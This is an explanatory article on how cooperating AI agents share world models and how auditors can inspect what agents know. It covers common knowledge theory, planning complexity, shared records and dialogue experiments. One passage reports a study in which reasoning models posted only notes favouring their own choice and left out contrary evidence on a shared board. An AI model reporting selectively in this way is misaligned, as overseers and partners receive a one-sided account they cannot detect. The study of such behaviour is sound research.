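# Shared world models among cooperating AI agents, and whether agents can audit what each other know

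## What an agent's world model is and what it means to share one

A shared world model is a picture of a situation that two or more AI agents hold in common and act on together. An agent is an AI system that observes, decides and acts over many steps. Today it is usually a language model (a neural network that continues text) with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and sometimes a robot body. When agents divide a job, for example when one plans while another writes code, or when two robots tidy a house, each sees only part of what matters. Some of what an agent has taken in is stored as text that anyone can open, and some as long lists of numbers that no one can read directly. The people who oversee the agents therefore can't tell just by looking whether two agents agree, or what either of them has got wrong.

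An agent's *world model* is the information inside it that it uses to infer the current state of the world and predict what will follow from its actions. Researchers differ on how much weight to give each part of this definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) contrasts using a world model to understand the present situation with using it to predict how that situation will change, and argues that in the physical world understanding comes first and prediction serves it. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. A *belief* is information that an agent holds as true and uses in acting, whether or not it says so. Saying that an agent has beliefs does not imply that it is conscious.

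### Two robots and a cup

Two household robots start in different rooms. One, the finder, has opened a drawer in the study, seen a dirty cup inside and shut the drawer. The other, the washer, is in the kitchen and has never been in the study. Only the washer can wash things. Because the drawer is closed, the washer can't see the cup from the study door, so it must search the house or learn from the finder where the cup is.

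In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) put a four-legged robot and a humanoid, each controlled by its own language model, into simulated homes. The two started in different rooms and couldn't see inside unopened furniture. Only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour or switch on objects. Each agent kept a private "world graph", a tree running from house to room to furniture to object. The graph grew as the agent explored, and the software converted it to text for the language model to read.

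### Where the information sits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, and they ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works. The *context* is the text the model can read at a given moment, such as instructions, observations, results from tools, and messages from a partner. Each token of the context passes through a stack of *layers*, and every layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token position.

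Most layers also derive two lists from the activation, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a query from the newest position with the keys of the earlier positions and blends the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. The keys and values of text the model has already processed do not change, so the software stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them.

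| Where | How information gets in | What the finder might have there about the cup | Can a person read it as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | That cups hold drinks and usually live in kitchens | No |
| Context | Text arrives from people, sensors, tools and other agents | "The cup is in the top drawer of the study desk" | Yes |
| Activations and KV cache | The model computes them as it reads the context | Thousands of numbers computed from that sentence | No |
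| Outside memory | The agent writes to files or a database | A line in yesterday's log | Yes, where the entry is text |

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents store what they have learned, makes nearly the same distinctions. It recommends explicit, text-like memory for legal and other high-stakes work, because a person can inspect and correct it and trace a decision back to a particular entry. Weights suit general knowledge better than news about a drawer, since changing them requires costly retraining and can erase older memories. Activations and KV caches save time and preserve fine detail, and the survey counts their low readability as an advantage for privacy.

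The form of a memory is partly an engineering choice. *KEEP* (2026) describes a memory system for robot planners that stores past experience as KV cache, because a model that stores its memories as text must process all that text again each time it plans. The system keeps the cache in slower, larger memory and loads only the segments relevant to the current decision. A note about the study drawer could be stored in either form, but the owner of the house could read it only if it were stored as text.

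### Four meanings of "sharing"

The claim that the finder and the washer share a world model could mean that they use the same ontology, that they hold the same beliefs, that each knows what the other believes, or that their internal states have the same form. The robots can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Both robots may share an ontology, dividing the house into rooms, furniture and objects, with terms for "cup", "inside" and "dirty". Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's agents shared one from the outset, since both kept the same kind of tree. A shared ontology gives the robots a common language but no beliefs about particular objects. At the start of the task, the finder has a belief about the cup, the washer has none, and neither knows what the other has seen. If two companies built the robots around different language models, the washer's network could not use the finder's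 activations without some conversion.

Now suppose the washer goes into the study while the finder is elsewhere, opens the drawer, and closes it again. Both robots believe that the cup is in the drawer, and neither knows that the other believes it. They could agree in this way even with different ontologies. The washer's map might contain only coordinates and a category of washable things, with one such thing marked at the drawer's location. Whether the two robots hold the same belief depends on a translation between their descriptions, and they agree only on what the translation covers. If the finder also records the cup as a birthday present, nothing on the washer's map corresponds to that.

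Agents can also share a false belief. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give a clear example, in which two agents had to carry a kettle and other things to the entryway and later to the dining room. At the first step, one agent announced that it had moved the kettle. Its partner had just failed to find a kettle but confirmed the claim a step later, and the pair built the rest of their plan on it. The simulated house did not contain a kettle at any step. The agents had completed 83% of the same task when they could not talk, but completed none of it with dialogue. This is a single episode with a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it was picked to illustrate a failure.

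Knowing what the other robot believes is different again, because it does not require agreement. Suppose the washer sees a child carry the cup from the drawer into the garden, and the finder does not. The washer can predict that the finder will still head for the drawer. Its world model therefore contains the finder's belief, as a fact about the finder, along with its own contrary belief about the cup. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) classifies 207 human and software agents from 90 data-analysis systems and treats awareness of other agents and their tasks as part of an agent's world model. Such awareness can be one-sided, as in the cup example. It can also be mutual, with each agent knowing that the other knows, and so on without end (common knowledge). Both differ from what the two robots could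 work out by pooling all their information (distributed knowledge).

Agents can also share the form of their internal states without sharing beliefs. If both robots run copies of one language model, their activations have the same length and layout, and an engineer could in principle copy a KV cache from the finder to the washer. Until someone does, the copies have read different inputs, so only one has a belief about the cup, and neither knows anything about its partner. They can even plan in different ontologies, if one robot's instructions use rooms and furniture and the other's use grid squares. The difference in ontology is less complete than the others, because both copies learned the same concepts in training and could switch from one description to the other.

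A message saying where the cup is gives the washer the missing belief if the washer has the concepts to understand the message. But the finder does not know that it arrived until the washer replies or acts on it.

### What is present, what is used and what the agent would say

An auditor is a person, model or agent that examines another model, called the subject model. It can test what information the subject contains, what information the subject uses, or how the subject would answer if questioned. The results can differ, and much confusion about what AI systems "know" comes from treating the three as the same.

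Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give an exact meaning to presence. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let *w* be the state of the real living room. A camera α turns it into input, and the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into activations. A world model is a simplified version of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain that model if there is a simple function *g* for which

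φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

where φ is the direct route from the room to the floor plan, the one a person with a tape measure would take. Reading the plan off the network and drawing it from the room must give the same result, at least approximately. The definition covers only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions aside.

The function *g* must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the floor plan by itself from raw camera data, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues usually mean a linear function. They also count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. This condition matters for agents like the simulated robots, whose input already includes a written list of what is where. Finding that list in their activations would not by itself show that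 they had learned a world model.

A network can hold information that meets this definition without using it. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two parts, where the first contains the map but later layers use only the second. To find out whether a network uses its map, an experimenter has to alter the map and see whether the output changes.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, assigned fruit names to the points of a grid and showed a language model only a random walk across it, a list of 48 to 80 names in which each fruit was next to the previous one on the grid. They then gave the model a few pairs of fruits that lay two steps apart in a fixed direction and asked it to complete a new pair. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned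 In-Context*, had already found that models can encode such a layout and still fail to use it. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 worked examples before the question, each from a different grid with the fruits rearranged. Accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 models in the main test and on all five grid shapes.

The worked examples had not improved the map. A small classifier that read from the activations which fruits were neighbours did about equally well with and without them. Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that carried the map, two or four at a time in a space of several thousand. This hurt predictions more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger with worked examples than without. The same information was present in both conditions, but it contributed more to the answer when there were examples. The researchers note that comparing against random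 directions rules out the effect of deleting just anything, but not the effect of deleting other material that matters to the task. The examples also shifted the map into different directions, and a classifier trained on runs with examples failed on runs without them, although the map was there. An auditor relying on such a classifier could wrongly conclude that the map was missing.

A model's activations can also contain information that its answers leave out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. It measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A linear classifier on the activations beat every score based on the model's output probabilities, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for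 Gemma but 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it in any of 1,000 attempts.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024 that failed to state the answer, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they withheld it on purpose. The classifier's success also doesn't show that the models used the information, so it doesn't show a belief under the definition above. An agent can also say something without holding it as a belief. The agent that announced it had moved the kettle reported at the next step that it could not find one.

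### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor's access to a system determines which of these questions it can answer. With *black-box access*, it can query the system and observe what the system says and does. With *white-box access*, it can also see the system's inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists these as weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output), and argues that white-box access allows far more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system and works however the system is built. The two positions are compatible because the second sets only a minimum.

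An auditor with black-box access can learn what an agent says. It can also learn something about what information the agent uses, for example by telling the finder that the cup has moved and watching where the finder goes. Detecting information that the agent never states or acts on requires white-box access, unless that information is in a text file the auditor is allowed to open. The washer normally has only black-box access to the finder, so it relies on the finder's messages and movements. The company that operates both robots could inspect their internals, unless it rents its language models from a provider that returns only text.

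## What agents must know about each other to act together

Once the washer has the finder's message about the cup, it can fetch the cup even if the finder never learns that the message arrived. But if the two robots are moving a glass table, they have to lift at the same moment, because the table tips over if only one of them lifts. Each robot therefore needs some assurance that the other will lift. Decades before language models existed, computer scientists and economists worked out how much assurance such jobs require, mostly by studying computer networks and games.

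### What a group can know

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define an agent's knowledge in terms of its history, which is everything it started with and has observed or received since. Agent *i* knows a fact φ, written *K*ᵢφ, if φ is true in every possible course of events that would have given the agent the same history. A finder that shut the drawer an hour ago does not know that the cup is still inside if a child could have taken it since then. The finder only believes it, since known facts are always true under this definition.

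Under this definition, an agent counts as knowing everything that follows from its history, even consequences it never works out. The definition therefore sets an upper limit on what an agent can know, because no amount of reasoning will let the agent answer a question with certainty if its history does not settle the answer.

A group can stand in several relations to a fact:

| State of knowledge | Definition | Example |
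|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge, *D*φ | φ follows from everything the members know, taken together | The finder knows that the cup is in the desk, and the washer knows that the desk is in the garage. Neither knows that the cup is in the garage |
| Someone knows, *S*φ | At least one member knows φ | Only the finder has opened the drawer |
| Mutual knowledge, *E*φ | Every member knows φ | Each robot has opened the drawer while the other was away |
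| Common knowledge, *C*φ | *E*φ, *EE*φ, *EEE*φ and so on without end | The robots look into the drawer together, in full view of each other |

Each state implies the ones above it. Halpern and Moses also describe them with a graph. Each dot is a situation that could arise, and a link joins two dots if some member of the group cannot tell them apart. A fact φ is mutual knowledge if it is true at the dot for the actual situation and at every dot one link away. It is common knowledge if it is true at every dot that a chain of links of any length can reach from there, so φ is not common knowledge if even one chain leads to a situation where it is false.

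What agents can do sometimes depends on the levels of knowledge between mutual and common knowledge. In the muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses use as their first example, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy. If their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, they will answer "no" forever. If he first announces to them together that at least one of them is muddy, they answer "no" once and then "yes". Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered "yes" the first time. She already knew there was mud, but she learned from the announcement that Bob knew it too. Whispering the same words to each child in secret would have made no difference.

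Processors that share one memory and know only what is in it have no such gaps, so all the levels are equivalent. Language-model agents that work from one shared file come close to this, but they read the file at different times and keep separate contexts, so one may have read a line that its partner has not.

### The coordinated attack

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is certain that the other will too.

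General A sends "attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A will not attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also gets through, so A now knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A would not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the problem repeats, because each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

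A short proof shows that no cleverer scheme would work. Suppose some scheme guarantees a joint attack once a certain number of messages have been delivered, and that no smaller number would suffice. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The scheme never lets one general attack alone, so the other must attack even if that message is lost. A smaller number would therefore have sufficed, which is a contradiction. The number cannot be zero either, because B would then never have heard of the plan.

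Halpern and Moses trace the failure to common knowledge. They prove that if a scheme never lets one general attack alone, then whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that communication cannot create common knowledge where messages may fail to arrive. In that setting, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time had no message got through. Two agents with a perfect shared clock do have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five, but this comes from the clock. The generals would not attack if no message got through, so an attack can never be common knowledge, and they never attack. Allowing them to attack at different times does not help, because no scheme that ever leads to an attack can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

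Agents can fail to gain common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose that a message takes either no time or exactly one second, and neither agent can tell which. The sender must wait a second before it knows that the receiver knows the message. It takes another second before the sender knows that the receiver knows this. Each further level takes one more second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If every message took exactly one second, and both agents knew it, they would have common knowledge after one second. In real systems, there is always some uncertainty about when the machines started and how long a message takes. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can gain common knowledge of anything new.

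### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a thousand levels of "I know that you know" may not be an adequate substitute for common knowledge. Two players each choose A or B in one of two situations, *a* or *b*, of which *a* is more likely. Both gain *M* if they both choose A in situation *a* or both choose B in situation *b*. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses *L*, which is larger than *M*, and every other outcome is worth zero. A is therefore the safe choice.

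Only the first player learns which situation has arisen. If it is *b*, that player's computer sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

Suppose the chance of loss is 0.1 and, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, situation *a* has probability 0.51.

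1. In situation *a*, the first player sends nothing and chooses A.
2. A second player who has received nothing is either in situation *a*, with probability 0.51, or in situation *b* with the message lost, with probability 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. Situation *a* is about ten times as likely, so this player chooses A.
3. A first player who sent one message and got no reply knows that the situation is *b*. Either the message was lost (0.1) or the reply was (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the message never arrived is 0.1/0.19, about 53%, and in that case the second player chooses A. Choosing B brings at best 0.47*M* − 0.53*L*, which is a loss, so the first player chooses A.
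4. The second player's position after one message is the same, and so is each later position. The same odds of 53 to 47 come up every time.

Both players choose A however many messages they exchange, although both know that B would give them a higher payoff. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp break, because both choosing B is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) under common knowledge but not at any finite level of mutual knowledge. This result assumes that the first player chooses A in situation *a*. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) points out a second equilibrium, in which both players always choose B. That equilibrium disappears if choosing B lowers their payoffs in situation *a*.

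The automatic replies keep the players from both choosing B in situation *b*. If the computers sent only one message, the first player would be 90% sure that it had arrived, and both could choose B as long as 0.9*M* exceeded 0.1*L*.

### Why agents often manage without common knowledge

The generals in the coordinated attack problem require certainty that they will attack together, but most agents can act without such certainty. Halpern and Moses note that a scheme can make it highly probable that both generals attack if either does. The probability agents need depends on how much harm a failure would do.

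In the glass table example, lifting together is worth +1, lifting alone is worth −5, and leaving the table is worth 0. Only the finder can see when the hallway is clear, so the washer needs a message before it lifts. Each message arrives with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The averages below cover only times when the hallway is clear.

| Rule | Both lift | One lifts alone | Neither lifts | Average value |
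|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finder sends one message and lifts regardless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| The washer lifts if it gets the message, and the finder lifts only if it gets an acknowledgement | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 |
| The finder sends three copies and lifts regardless | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 − 0.005 = 0.994 |

Waiting for an acknowledgement makes the result worse. It protects the finder from lifting alone, but the washer lifts alone whenever the acknowledgement is lost. Making the washer wait for a further confirmation moves the risk back to the finder and lowers the average to 0.324. Each extra round multiplies the average by 0.9. Repeating the message works better because it reduces the chance of a mismatch instead of passing the risk from one robot to the other. An acknowledgement can still save effort if the finder uses it only to decide whether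 to resend, and lifts either way.

In 1989 the economists Monderer and Samet proposed a measure that explains the difference. They replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*" at every level of the hierarchy, and called the result common *p*-belief. When at least one of the three copies has arrived, the washer is certain that the plan is on, and the finder is 99.9% sure that the washer has the message. Each robot can count on the other being at least that sure, so they have common 0.999-belief. In the mail game, a player whose last message went unanswered always thinks it more likely than not that the message was lost, no matter how many replies came before.

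The robots need only enough confidence to make lifting worth the risk. If the finder thinks that the washer will lift with probability *p*, lifting brings *p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 5/6. One message is therefore enough if it raises *p* to 0.9, but not if it raises it only to 0.8. Sending three copies helps more when each can be lost independently. If a closed door blocks either all three or none, sending three is worth 0.40, the same as sending one.

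Many jobs do not need exact timing. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval, or eventually, or by a stated time on their own clock. A broadcast that reaches everyone within two seconds of each other gives the first form, which is enough for actions that may be two seconds apart. Some designers do not require common knowledge. Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, require mutual knowledge instead. They measure how quickly a network of agents regains accurate beliefs after a disturbance and how long it then keeps them.

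### Planning for a team that cannot pool what it sees

The table problem has one decision and one thing to communicate. Over many steps, agents must choose actions while each sees something different and while their actions change what the others will see. The standard model is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. For two agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it as

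⟨*S*, *A*₁, *A*₂, *P*, *R*, Ω₁, Ω₂, *O*, *T*⟩

*S* is the set of possible world states, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the sets of actions available to each agent. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) is the probability that actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ change state *s* to *s*′. *R* is a single reward for the whole team, which makes the agents cooperative. Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of observations the agents can make, *O* gives the probability of each pair of observations, and *T* is the number of steps.

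Each agent follows a local policy, a rule that maps the sequence of its own observations so far to its next action. A solution is the pair of local policies with the highest expected total reward. The agents can agree on both policies beforehand, but once they start, each must choose its actions using only its own observations.

Even a small problem has a huge number of these policies. An agent with two possible observations and two actions, acting once after each of ten observations, needs an action for each of 2,046 observation sequences, which gives 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies. An agent planning alone has just as many, but it can summarise its history as a *belief state*, a probability for each state of the world, and choose the best action for that belief. In a team, the best action for one agent depends on what its partner will do, which depends on observations that the agent has not seen.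 A planner for the team therefore cannot choose one agent's action for one sequence without also choosing the partner's actions for every sequence the partner might have seen.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when *T* is finite. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the size of the problem, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve every instance of the problem in polynomial time, which is proven here but only strongly suspected for many other hard problems. The version with one central planner is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though probably not quickly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*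 (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state.

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe prove that the jump in complexity disappears when agents can communicate without penalty. Agents then lose nothing by broadcasting everything they observe, because a fully informed team can always imitate a less informed one. After each broadcast every agent has the same information, so the team can plan as a single agent, and its planning problem is PSPACE-complete. If the pooled observations always reveal the exact state of the world, the problem becomes P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein reach the same P-complete case and add that if messages carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as with no messages, because the penalty may be too large for messages to be worth sending.

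The reduction assumes that messages carry no penalty, are large enough to hold an agent's whole observation, and are certain to reach every agent before the next action. It also assumes that the agents interpret messages in the same way and have agreed on a plan in advance. Together, these assumptions give the agents the common knowledge that the generals could not get. The theorem also concerns how hard it is to find the best plan, and agents can still use an excellent channel badly. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's robots got in each other's way less when they could talk, but they completed fewer tasks.

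### A belief that every agent can compute

Agents that can't share all their information can usually share some of it. For example, they may see each other's actions or receive the same announcements. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) shows how to build a plan on this shared information.

Their method splits each agent's information into a common part, which all the agents have, and a private part. It then adds an imaginary coordinator who sees only the common part. Because the coordinator does not know what the washer has seen, it gives the washer a *prescription* rather than a direct order. A prescription is a rule that covers every case: "if you have seen the cup, go to the kitchen; otherwise search the study". Each agent applies its prescription to its own private information.

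The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because each agent has the common information and the agreed planning rule and can work out what the coordinator would have prescribed for everyone. The coordinator's belief is called a *public belief*. It assigns a probability to every combination of world state and private information given only the common history, so all the agents can compute it and get the same answer.

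Actions update the public belief. Suppose the public belief is that the washer has seen the cup with probability 0.5, and the washer follows the prescription above. If everyone then sees the washer go to the kitchen, the probability rises to 1, although the washer has sent no message. If the prescription were for the washer to go to the kitchen whether or not it had seen the cup, the probability would stay at 0.5.

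The method turns a problem with many planners into one with a single planner, the coordinator, which has a belief state. The complexity result still applies, because at every step the coordinator must give each agent a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible private observation. With ten possible observations and four actions, each agent has 4¹⁰ possible prescriptions, more than a million.

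Foerster and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning in 2019 with the *Bayesian Action Decoder*, a system that plays the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players try to lay cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can give a limited number of hints, each identifying all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

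In Hanabi, the common information is everything that happens on the table, including hints, plays and discards. In a two-player game, each player's private information is their partner's hand. The system keeps a public belief about both hands, and a neural network turns this belief into a prescription, which assigns an action to each hand a player might be looking at. When a player acts, the system rules out the hands for which the prescription would have given a different action, and the remaining possibilities form the new public belief. A player learns about its own cards from its partner's choice to discard instead of giving a hint, as well as from the content of hints.

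There are far too many possible pairs of hands to list, so the system stores an approximation with a separate set of probabilities for each card. In two-player games it averaged about 24 points out of 25, better than any earlier published program. Its players used the same network, had trained together and saw every move without loss or delay, so their public history was common knowledge.

### Whether a person could inspect a public belief

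In two-player Hanabi, a person with the record of play and a copy of the network could audit the approximate public belief about the players' cards by recomputing it after every move, without seeing either hand. This belief fits in a table of 250 probabilities, because the players hold ten cards between them and there are 25 kinds of card. The table gives separate probabilities for each card, so it leaves out connections between cards, such as the fact that only one of two cards can be the single red 5.

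The auditor needs the network as well as the record, because agents that train together can develop private conventions. For example, an agent may use a hint about red cards to tell its partner something unrelated to red. An onlooker with only the record and the rules of the game could see every move and still arrive at the wrong belief. The belief is "public" in the sense that all the agents can compute it, but people may lack what they need to do so.

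A public belief also leaves out private information. Each Hanabi player knows which cards its partner holds, while the public belief gives only probabilities for them. If the finder has discovered the cup but has neither said so nor acted on it, the public belief will include at most a probability that it has found the cup. An auditor can learn from the public belief what the agents may take for granted about each other, but it would have to examine the finder to learn what the finder has seen.

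Language-model agents rarely keep a public belief in this form. They share a history, usually a log of messages, and each agent draws its own conclusions as it reads. Those conclusions are in its activations, and two different models may draw different ones from the same log. A person can read the shared evidence in the log, but not the beliefs the agents formed from it.

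## Shared records and dialogue in plain language

Agents can build a shared world model in plain language by keeping a record they all consult, such as a log, map or database, or by sending each other messages. A person can read both, but the text can look orderly even when agents use the same word differently, leave something out or believe a false report.

### Agreeing on terms in advance

Before two programs can use one record, their designers have to agree on what its entries mean. In *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993), Thomas Gruber defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice, this is a document that defines the programs' terms and gives rules for using them. For the finder and the washer, one rule might be that anything inside a container is in the same room as the container. A robot that reads that the cup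 is inside the desk and the desk is in the garage can then infer that the cup is in the garage.

According to Gruber, an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the definitions in that ontology. An engineer can therefore test commitment with only black-box access to the agent.

In the early 1990s, American researchers designed KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a language for messages between programs. Each message has labelled fields for its purpose (such as "tell" or "ask"), its content, the language of the content, and the ontology that defines its terms. A program that receives "inside(cup, desk)" can look up the sender's definition of "inside", or reject the message if it doesn't have that ontology.

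The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, kept the ontology field in its own agent language and also defined message types by what the sender believes. Under its rules, the finder may "inform" the washer that the cup is in the desk only if the finder believes this and does not think the washer already has a view on it. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that no outsider could check whether an agent obeyed such rules, because checking would require access to the agent's beliefs.

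Most language-model agents exchange plain English without a formal ontology, since they learned the ordinary meanings of words in training. Their designers therefore do not have to define words such as "cup", but there is also no definition to consult when two agents use a word differently.

### Boards, memories and protocols

The oldest design for a shared record among cooperating programs is the blackboard. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, consisted of separate programs that specialised in sounds, syllables, words or phrases. Each program monitored a common data structure, the blackboard, for entries it could use and posted its own guesses there instead of sending them directly to other programs. A word that one program proposed could therefore help another to settle a doubtful syllable. An engineer could read the board at any point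 to see the current guesses and what supported them.

Language-model agents now use similar boards. In a system that Salemi and colleagues described in 2025, one agent posts a request for data, and other agents, each responsible for some of the files, decide for themselves whether they can answer it. Other systems keep a knowledge graph, a set of named things joined by labelled links, such as "inside" from the cup to the desk. Zep, a memory service that Rasmussen and colleagues described in 2025, records when the fact in each link became true and stopped being true, and when the system recorded and retired it. When a new message contradicts an old link, the system marks when the link stopped being valid but doesn't delete it. An auditor can therefore see what the graph contained last Tuesday as well as what it contains now.

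Current protocols standardise how agents connect to tools and to each other. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to link AI applications to outside tools and data. For each tool it offers, an MCP server provides a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the tool's inputs and their types. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and agents exchange messages and track tasks through states such as "working" and "completed". Google designed A2A to work between agents that do not reveal their memory or internal reasoning to each other.

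Both protocols fix the form of an exchange and leave most of the meaning to the developers. A schema can require "location" to be text, but it cannot ensure that two agents mean the same table by "the kitchen table". A2A defines where "completed" falls in its sequence of states, but the agent that did the work decides whether the cup is clean enough to count. Developers can refer to a common ontology in their messages, but neither protocol requires this.

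### How records go wrong

Entries go stale when the world changes and nobody reports it. Zep closes an old link only when newer information arrives, so if a child moves the cup unseen, the graph will be wrong. If the cup has a 10% chance of being moved in any hour, an entry that was correct when written has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of still being correct seven hours later. To allow for this, a reader who reads "the cup is in the desk" also needs to know when the cup was last seen.

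A word or number with two meanings can do more damage, because no entry contradicts another. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one team's software recorded the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another team's software received the files intact but read the figures as newton-seconds, a unit about 4.45 times smaller. Two household robots could make the same kind of mistake if one writes "clean" for a cup it has rinsed and the other takes it to mean disinfected.

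An agent can also act on something it never wrote down. If the finder notices a crack in the cup and so leaves it in the drawer, the log may show only that the finder closed the drawer. Someone who reads only the log can't tell that anything is missing.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the experimenter can see such omissions. Five agents choose between two job candidates, and the stronger candidate is the one with the greater number of favourable findings. All five read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has private notes with two findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, although all the findings together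 favour the stronger by eleven to eight. In each of three rounds, each agent publishes a recommendation and may post one of its notes on a shared board.

Models that reason at length before answering mostly posted notes that supported their own choice and left out notes that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that does not reason in this way, more often posted enough evidence on the board to settle the question. It used that evidence less well but still gained more from discussion. The experiment does not show that the reasoning models meant to mislead anyone, since an agent might post whatever seems most relevant to the answer it favours. Either way, a person reading the board would see a one-sided selection with no sign that other evidence existed.

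### Two robots that can talk

Agents that talk can ask about what a record leaves out. In theory, a team that can exchange messages reliably and without penalty can plan as though it were a single agent. In May 2026, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür reported a test of whether language models gain anything like this from conversation. They added a message channel to PARTNR, a set of household tasks for two simulated robots. Software can check whether the robots meet each task's conditions. For example, one task requires them to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves.

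The two robots started in different rooms, each with a private world graph. The software carried out every physical action without error, so faulty execution could not explain a failure. In the silent condition, the robots could not exchange messages. In the second condition, a robot had to give up its action at that moment to send a message. In the third, it could attach a message to any action. The researchers tested both messaging conditions with a prompt that told the robots to write sparingly and with one that encouraged them to write. They defined conflict as the share of joint decisions in which both robots chose the same action on the same target.

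| Condition (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Tasks fully completed | Average share of each task completed | Conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed messages, sparing | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.8 |
| Costed messages, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.2 |
| Free messages, sparing | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.2 |

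Conversation almost eliminated the duplicated effort, but the robots completed fewer tasks. Messages that carried a cost also lowered the success rate for the other two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku by 0.368 and Mistral Large by 0.050. All three models date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

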